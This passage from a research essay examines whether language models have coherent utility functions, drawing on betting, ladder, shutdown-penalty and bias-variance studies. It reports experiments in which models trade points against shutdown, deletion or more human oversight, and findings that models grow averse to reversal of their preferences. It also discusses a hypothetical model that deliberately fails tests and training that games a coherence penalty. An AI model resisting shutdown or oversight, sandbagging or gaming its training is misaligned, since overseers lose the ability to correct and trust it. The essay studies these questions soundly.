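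They then studied the risk preferences of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. With reasoning on and no instructions about mood, it switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble's average payoff became larger. It treated stated probabilities nearly at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. More reasoning therefore moved choices toward maximizing expected value, whereas in Bini and colleagues' experiment newer and larger models moved away from the answers that counted as rational. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the direction of the change depends on whether capability comes from a new generation of training or from longer reasoning.

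Qwen3-4B kept some departures from expected utility theory even when it reasoned. One was ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. If both preferences are strict, they imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the second urn, which is impossible. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave the human-like answer to a question of this kind every time. Two years later, Tak and colleagues reported near-complete ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B.

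Ambiguity aversion seems to persist, though it may not be an error. Andrews points out that some people would want a system facing real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity, and economists have theories of rational choice that allow it. For example, an agent might judge each bet by the worst probability it considers possible. The aversion's persistence is equally consistent with an uncorrected bias and a stable preference.

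In the coffee mug experiment described earlier, people asked more to sell a mug than choosers thought it was worth. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. It set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, and other reasoning models showed similar results. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to set prices that seem fair to the other side. If so, an apparent error in valuing an object may come from a goal that the experiment did not include.

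A model's choices can also be consistent under each prompt but differ between prompts. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it never gambled, and when they told it to feel anger, it gambled more, even when gambling had the worse average payoff. Its scores on the axioms fell only slightly. An observer could fit one utility function to the model's choices under the neutral prompt and a very different one to its choices under the fear prompt. Each function might be accurate for its own prompt but would not predict the model's choices under the other.

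### Betting against a model's probabilities

Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 how to exploit language models' inconsistencies, using Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their intransitive preferences. They also proposed repairs that adjust a model's answers after it has given them.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Each question went to a separate session, as if from a different user.

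In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sell the same amount of the last. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.0334/3, or about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

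The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were usually more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than coherence. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and the other newer models, so a later release didn't always mean greater coherence. The profits depend on the questions and settings, so this ranking might not hold for others.

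For GPT-OSS-120B, the errors were mostly systematic. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging its answers reduced the errors only a little. The errors also depended on irrelevant details. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to a question made the probabilities less coherent, and a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% reduced coherence even more. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all fourteen probabilities in one query, however, the incoherence almost disappeared.

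Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some incoherence between separate prompts is unavoidable for a system that chooses its answers by predicting the next word. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "yes" when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked whether either is true. These probabilities are coherent, but if the model always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm that one of them is true. Goldstein argues that a similar mismatch makes such a model's choices between actions cyclical.

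His argument assumes, among other things, that the model stays uncertain about which statement of a probability or preference should come next. Training might remove most of that uncertainty, and his result doesn't establish how large the losses must be. GPT-OSS-120B's losses were small. His more useful suggestion for inferring goals is to distinguish the model from the agent that may exist within a single conversation. That agent could be coherent even if the model is not. An observer who pools answers from many conversations may then be trying to infer one set of preferences when there are several.

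A model can also have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences that don't fit each other. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) asks models for probabilities and checks whether these account for their choices. The probabilities don't fully account for the choices, though the gap is relatively small for the strongest models. Andrews describes a stricter test, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain a list of investments. The test is based on a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. He found no case where it had been applied to language models.

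### Training a model to pass

Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. A program would invent choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty. For probabilities, the penalty would be the guaranteed betting profit, and for purchases it would be 1 minus the cost efficiency index. No one would have to label the right answers. The program could also describe each problem in several ways and penalize the model if its choices changed with the wording.

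The conditions are appealing because they are both necessary and sufficient. If a set of answers satisfies them, no further test of those answers can show that the model isn't maximizing some utility function. But Andrews stresses that training toward a penalty of zero doesn't determine which utility function the model maximizes, so a perfectly consistent model's probabilities and goals "could be terrible."

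The penalty does not determine which week's purchase the first shopping assistant changes. The assistant can become consistent by changing either one, while still spending $9 each week (and buying half packets).

| | Week 1 (coffee $2, tea $1) | Week 2 (coffee $1, tea $2) | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 coffees, 1 tea | 1 coffee, 4 teas | |
| First repair | 4 coffees, 1 tea | 4 coffees, 2.5 teas | Buy 4 coffees, then tea |
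| Second repair | 2.5 coffees, 4 teas | 1 coffee, 4 teas | Buy 4 teas, then coffee |

Each repair changes one purchase, which removes the violation and brings the penalty to zero. If the office later has only $4 and both drinks cost $1, the assistant will buy only coffee after the first repair and only tea after the second. Its purchases before training don't support either prediction over the other. Which repair it ends up with may depend on the order of the training problems or on small details of the model, without anyone having chosen it.

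In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models against a program that looked for guaranteed profits from their probabilities. The profit from inconsistent answers to a statement and its negation fell by a factor of about a hundred, and the models also improved on a kind of inconsistency that the training had not covered. But half of the runs produced models whose probabilities were coherent but uninformative. For example, a model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of one half can't lose to a bettor who bets on both. Rewarding calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, fixed this in the smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost certain of its answers to most questions, which Dragonevskiy suspects is partly another way of avoiding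 the training penalty.

Calibration works as a remedy because predictions about events can be checked against what happens, but preferences have no comparable check. A penalty on inconsistent purchases could lead the shopping assistant to spend half its money on each good, and no outcome would show that this preference was wrong.

Direct training would also change what an observer can learn from consistency. If a model becomes more consistent without being trained to, one possible reason is that a goal has begun to guide its choices in many situations, but if developers have rewarded consistency, a high score may show only that the training worked. An observer who kept a record of the model's earlier choices could see which ones had changed. For the shopping assistant, that would distinguish the first repair from the second, but it would not show whether either one corrected a mistake or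 gave the assistant a new preference.

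## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated a utility function for each of 23 language models, going beyond earlier tests of consistency. The functions fitted the choices of more capable models better, and the researchers concluded that large models have coherent values of their own. Later studies that used different questions cast doubt on that conclusion.

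The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes (510 in the list that later researchers reused), such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and told it to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. The model answered each question twenty times, ten with the outcomes in each order. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used only 8,965 to fit each utility function. They favored pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

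### A mean and a variance for every outcome

They fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It supposes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The language model takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so it chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

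where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a kayak's utility has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a coffee mug's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference in utility then has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the model chooses the kayak with probability Φ(0.6/0.5) = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.88. As with Boltzmann rationality, doubling all the means and standard deviations would not change any probability.

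The researchers judged the fit by whether it predicted the more frequent choice in pairs they had held back. The table compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. The last column shows how each measure varied with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favored outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
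| Held-back pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (using the logarithm of the chance) |

High scores on these three measures don't require anything like values. If a program always picked the alphabetically first outcome, it would choose the same way every time, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them exactly.

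The lottery results are harder to dismiss. The researchers compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker (−0.68) for events with no stated probability, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the scale of utilities from choices between gambles, while the Thurstonian model derives it from how often choices between the same options vary. Nothing forces these two scales to agree, so their closer agreement in higher-scoring models is informative.

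Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time.

### Where the errors go

In a Thurstonian model, the more probable choice is always the outcome with the higher mean, so the model can't reproduce a cycle. Suppose the collector chooses chess set A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. If the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three sets the same mean and predicts a 50% chance for each choice, so it treats her fairly regular choices as noise. For GPT-4o, the fit gets 8% of held-out pairs wrong. Some of those answers may be random, but others may be choices that GPT-4o makes consistently.

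The fitted utilities also don't show which answers depended on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 result into an even split, which the fit treats as equal utility. The researchers argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". In support, they show that averaging over orders improves the fit for a wide range of models.

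This is plausible, but the diner who switches desserts only for a large enough gain would behave the same way. GPT-4o may similarly have a range of amounts for which the order of the options determines its choice. If it also answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, it could hardly be indifferent at both amounts, since it presumably prefers $4,000 to $3,000.

A bias attached to the outcome itself is harder to detect because it doesn't worsen the fit. As with the chess player who always exchanges queens too often, the choices depend only on the sum of the bias and the outcome's value to the model, so the fitted mean includes both.

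This matters for the study's most disturbing result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b is enough for a rate of ten to one. A model that valued all lives equally, but had a fixed tendency of that size to pick answers mentioning Japan, would have exactly the same curves. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny ranking one country's people above another's when someone asks it outright. They take the choices to reveal its values, but the fit can't show whether the choices or the denial is the error.

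*Utility Engineering* checked for many superficial biases by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the wording and the labels, and putting questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. The checks would probably have revealed a tendency that depends on wording, but not one that depends on the subject of an outcome, because the subject stays the same in every version.

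The model's beliefs can also affect the fitted utilities. For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to the observation that it has been cured.

### Making one outcome steadily better

If a model prefers a kayak to a mug, it should also prefer a better kayak to the mug. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether fitted preferences extend to new outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list with a feature that could be stronger or weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best. In an invented example, these would run from a kayak that leaks badly, through an ordinary one, to a superb one.

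Human reviewers found problems with 35 ladders, and GPT-5.5 then audited 146. It compared every pair of steps in a ladder in both orders, wrote arguments for and against each step being a real improvement, and put the seven shuffled steps in order. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

In the main experiment, each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, a curve with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 45%.

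| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The sixteen configurations averaged 59.5%. GLM-4.5 Base, which had been through only the first stage of training, on predicting text, scored lowest, at 10.1%. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard, both with and without reasoning. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

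When GPT-5.4 Standard compared the steps of a ladder directly, without reasoning, it chose the higher step 99.0% of the time, so the failures don't come from disagreement about which steps are better. It prefers the better kayak to the ordinary one, yet may choose the ordinary one over the mug more often than it chooses the better one over it. In the clearest cases, its choices form a cycle like the collector's. Mazeika and colleagues probably found few cycles because three outcomes drawn at random from their list are usually far apart in value, while neighboring steps on a ladder are close.

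### How much the ladders show

The test is strict because a curve fails if it has even one small dip across its six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of the curves would pass. GPT-5.4 Nano's score without reasoning corresponds to a chance of about 20% per step. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum, so chance variation is a less likely explanation for the dips than it would be in an ordinary survey.

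Their softer measures give much better results. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77.2% of curves show a statistically reliable trend. They also fitted a regression to 80% of the pairs, using the step number and the comparison statement, and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the step numbers, this fell to 66.4%. Models clearly respond to the feature that the ladder varies. Even GLM-4.5 Base did so on 99% of ladders, although nearly all of its curves had a dip somewhere.

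The strict measure is too lenient in one respect, because a curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls and so passes. A model that always chose world politics over personal gifts would pass every comparison between them, even if the quality of the gift barely affected its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were notably flat, and with reasoning, only 58.0% of its curves showed a reliable trend, the lowest figure of any configuration. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a trend for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, including a drop from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from one-sided comparisons, in which the quality of the outcome hardly matters.

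Using models to build and audit the ladders is a smaller worry than it may seem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and then had the best score, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid came within a percentage point of it. GPT-5.5's audit removed the ladders whose order was doubtful, which should have made the test easier. Still, the only human check came before the audit. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighboring steps apart and suggest comparing the ladders with people's judgments.

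They also report that coherence was weakest on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. However, the set has only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, compared with 29 about American politics and policy.

### The case that coherence rises with capability

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that models will become more coherent with scale and explicit training. They cite Mazeika and colleagues on scale, and they interpret the ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues as showing substantial incoherence that reasoning reduces. Reasoning reduced incoherence in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

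The two sets of results on scale may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and coherence could rise steeply over that range and then level off. Distillation also makes size a poor guide, because a small recent model may get its coherence from the larger model it was distilled from. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini did much better than Nano, and the trend reversed only at the last step up in size.

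Jhaveri and colleagues add that developers now train models directly to behave consistently across prompts. This training may well make models consistent, but it need not determine which values they end up with, as with the shopping assistant. The evidence so far supports using a utility function as a good rough summary of a capable model's choices, but gives much less support to the claim that the model has one stable set of values that extends to new cases.

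### Asking for the same value in two ways

If a model's answers come from one utility function, different kinds of question should lead to the same function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a description of a person and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Their results therefore concern models' judgments of someone else's preferences, and those judgments could be inconsistent even if a model's own preferences were consistent.

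One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other described two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model answers that she would pay at most $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $360 and $380. She would gain $40 from X and $70 from Y, so Y's price would have to rise by $30 to make her indifferent. If the model answers $10 to the second kind of question, that is $20 less than its first two answers imply.

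Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and found the utility function that came closest to the average answers. Each answer then has three parts:

answer = value implied by the utility function + persistent discrepancy + noise.

A Thurstonian fit has no separate term for a persistent discrepancy between a language model's choices and its goals, so the discrepancy can shift the estimated means, inflate the variances or cause wrong predictions.

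The questions fell into nine groups, three for each kind of item. For five of the models, a single utility function failed a statistical test in all nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it failed in four. Depending on the model, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the fewest failures but also the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more, which makes a persistent discrepancy harder to detect.

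The two kinds of question gave reliably different values in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, and in 2% to 12.5% they favored opposite offers. An assistant booking flights for this person might therefore choose a different flight depending on how its developers phrased the question. Ford and colleagues can't say which answer is closer to the truth, because no real person answered the same questions. They also note that people are inconsistent when stating what they would pay, and that nobody has yet measured whether models are worse on these items.

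### Points against shutdown

Most outcomes in these studies have little to do with the model itself. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead offered eight models trade-offs that might matter to an AI system. Each model was told to maximize its points, then chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power, with a strength from 0 (none) to 10. One variant replaced the penalty with a reward of free time for choosing 2. Each model played 50 times at each strength.

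The six kinds of consequence gave 48 combinations of model and consequence. In 23 of them, the consequence's strength had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a combination as showing meaningful coherence only if the changes were large and always went in the same direction, and five (10.4%) met that standard. They classed another 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off.

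These figures understate how consistent the models were. GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 varied by 90 percentage points as the threatened restriction on its capabilities grew, but this was classed as weak because the change wasn't perfectly steady. A model that always chose 3 was classed as showing no trade-off, although a model could consistently care only about points or disbelieve the threats.

### Predicting the next version

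None of these studies fits a utility function to one version of a model and scores its predictions for the next. Mikaelson and colleagues' results allow a rough attempt, because they published a fitted curve for each combination:

P(choose 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − s))).

Here r is the strength of the consequence, s is the strength at which the model chooses 3 half the time, and β is negative if the model chooses 3 less often as r rises. The expression β(r − s) acts as the difference in utility between choosing 3 and not choosing it. The table shows how often GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 choose 3 at strength 5, as calculated from these curves.

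| Consequence | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 26% | 42% |
| Capability restrictions | 72% | 90% |
| More human oversight | 79% | Over 99% |
| Shutdown | 1% | 89% |
| Less computing power | 1% | 99% |
| Free time for choosing 2 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

GPT-4o's curves predict GPT-5's usual choice for deletion, capability restrictions and oversight, but are badly wrong for the other three. An observer would have concluded from GPT-4o that these models strongly dislike shutdown, although GPT-4o's results at strength 0 already gave reason to doubt this. Choosing 3 carried no risk of shutdown at that strength, yet GPT-4o's curve gives only a 10% chance of choosing it, while GPT-5's gives 97%. GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to the mention of shutdown than to the risk. Its fitted curve includes this apparent error as if it were a preference, and GPT-5 mostly doesn't make the same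 error.

Google's models changed just as much between versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no significant response to any of the six consequences, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to all of them. Any of these differences could come from better understanding of the game, different training or different goals, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

More encouragingly, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as MMLU scores rose, even across companies. The spread among models with similar scores had a correlation of −0.98 with MMLU. One capable model's utilities should therefore predict another's fairly well. But as capability rose, models also steadily became more averse to coercive power and more opposed to future reversals of their strongest preferences, so a function fitted to a weak model would get these values wrong for a more capable one.

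Developers can also change a model's utilities deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A utility function fitted before this training would have been outdated afterwards, even if the model's abilities had stayed the same.

The similarity between models makes success on the prediction test harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this similarity comes from overlapping training text. If so, utilities fitted to one version might predict the next version's choices because both learned from many of the same documents. An observer could check this by also predicting the new version's choices from utilities fitted to an unrelated company's model of similar capability. If those predictions were just as accurate,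 the first version's utilities would be little evidence of any goal particular to that line of models.

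## Consistent and scattered mistakes in larger models

Ford and colleagues asked each question fifteen times, which let them separate a persistent discrepancy in a model's answers from noise. On tasks with a known right answer, researchers can use the same method to separate consistent mistakes from scattered ones. A model that makes the same mistake every time may be aiming at something other than the right answer, but it is hard to see what a model could be aiming at if its mistakes differ each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how the balance between the two kinds of mistake changes as language models grow and as they reason for longer.

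### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a highly intelligent system would consistently pursue a single goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because people are intelligent but still change their goals and undermine their own plans. He proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and he and Hägele later tested the idea on language models.

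His first test was a small survey of researchers he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

However, the people ranking coherence often disagreed. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that an action can look incoherent to someone who doesn't see the good reason behind it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. He also asked them to judge how well a single fixed utility function explains each entity's behavior, which favors creatures with few, simple goals.

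### Dividing error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers one question many times. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

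error-incoherence = variance / error.

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scatter around the right answer.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this share behaves. Take a yes-or-no question, and score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right with probability q, its average score is q, so

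error = 1 − q

bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q(1 − q)

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / (1 − q) = q.

On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals accuracy. A model that is right 10% of the time scores 0.1, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99, even though the second model departs from its usual answer only once in a hundred tries.

Hägele and colleagues use these same formulas for their coding task, which comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. Each test scores 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails, so the error-incoherence for any single test is its pass rate.

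With more than two options, the measure also picks up whether the wrong answers agree. One of the paper's formulas, based on the Brier score, extends squared error to several options. If the model picks option c a fraction p_c of the time, the formula gives

error-incoherence = (1 − Σ p_c²) / (2(1 − q)).

For a question with four options, this works out as follows.

| Right answers | Wrong answers all the same | Wrong answers spread evenly over three options |
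|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The measure distinguishes consistent from scattered mistakes fairly well when the model is usually wrong. When the model is usually right, the measure gives almost the same value for both, and that value cannot fall below q whatever the pattern of mistakes.

The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a third formula, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithms of probabilities. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when a model answers with a single letter, this version comes to roughly

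(1 − m) / (1 − q),

where m is the share of answers that match the model's most common one. If the most common answer is right, m equals q and the result is 1, however rarely the model slips. They confirmed this by running the paper's own code on invented answers. A model that gave the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

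For the leading models, Hägele and colleagues mostly used a different format, in which the model gives a probability for each option. A model that assigns 80% to the right option every time has no variance, so it scores 0, while a model that picks the right letter 80% of the time scores close to 1, though it may be just as uncertain. The researchers report the same trends in both formats, but the scores depend on the format.

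### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025, and several families of open-weight models. Besides the coding problems, the models answered questions from MMLU and GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. They also answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

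Across all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much more scattered. They call the effect of length their most robust finding. The objection that error-incoherence mostly tracks accuracy does not apply to it, because accuracy fell or stayed level as reasoning grew longer.

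It is less clear that long reasoning causes the scatter. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible, while a short one can do so for only one answer. When models had a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the experiment reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise with size even on the hardest questions.

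In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups, and regards the increases for Qwen3 as noise. A member of Hägele's team replied that two of their three tests of scale showed a clear increase. But one of those two was the survey of researchers' opinions, and the other used very small models that the team trained for the purpose. The team's revised summary calls the relationship between size and error-incoherence "inconsistent," which seems right.

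### Why the share can rise while mistakes become rarer

Hägele and colleagues get a single number for a set of questions by adding up the variance and dividing by the total error. The example below uses invented numbers to apply the squared-error formula to two sets of ten yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | Model | How it answers | Total error | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
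| Hard | Small | Always wrong on 5, right 60% of the time on 5 | 7.00 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Hard | Large | Always wrong on 1, right 90% of the time on 9 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Easy | Small | Always wrong on 1, right 80% of the time on 9 | 2.80 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Easy | Large | Always wrong on 1, right 99% of the time on 9 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On the hard questions, the large model departs from its usual answer 9% of the time, compared with 20% for the small one. It is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because it is no longer reliably wrong on four questions. On the easy questions, the large model makes almost no random slips, so most of its remaining error comes from one question that it always gets wrong, possibly because the answer key is mistaken. The figures reproduce the pattern in the paper without any change in the models' goals.

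Graham and colleagues found something similar in the real data. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But four other measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three model families. These included how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. The same was true on GPQA.

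They argue that rising accuracy alone could produce the paper's trend. That is true on hard questions, but the easy questions in the table show that higher accuracy can also lower the figure. Hägele's team says it set out to measure what the remaining errors are like, not how common they are. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but the other four measures are better for judging whether larger models behave more erratically.

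Error-incoherence also depends on how many answers someone averages. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. A model that is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.11 without changing the model. Averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible.

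### From a consistent mistake to a goal

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. To get from errors to goals, they treat bias as the mark of a wrong goal and variance as the mark of having no consistent goal. But they measure bias against the task's target, not against what the model is aiming at. Earlier, x = g + b described an agent's average behavior as the sum of what it would do without mistakes and its systematic error. If t is the task's target, then

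bias = x − t = (g − t) + b.

The first part is a difference in aims and the second is a mistake, but the experiment measures only their sum. A model may consistently say that goldfish have three-second memories because the claim appeared often in its training data. This error doesn't show that the model aims to give false answers.

To distinguish learning a goal from learning to pursue it, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

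RobertM objects that the smaller networks lacked ability, not the right inclination, since they were all copying the same program and nothing suggests that they had a different goal. The reply was that a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that bias can come from either a lack of ability or a wrong inclination.

Variance is also ambiguous in this experiment. The networks always produced their most probable next digit, so the variance apparently comes from their different starting points. If a network always stopped halfway to the lowest point, its end points would be scattered around that point and could average out to it exactly. The network would then have variance and no bias, despite making the same mistake every time.

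Scattered mistakes can also serve a definite goal. Suppose a model's goal is to fail a test with four options per question, and it picks one of the three wrong answers at random each time. It achieves its goal every time, but its error-incoherence is 0.33 by the Brier formula and about 0.63 by the Kullback–Leibler formula. If the researchers recorded only whether each answer was right, its error-incoherence would be 0. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away models that secretly pursue goals of their own. A member of Hägele's team answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. That holds only if the researchers measure the outcome the model is pursuing.

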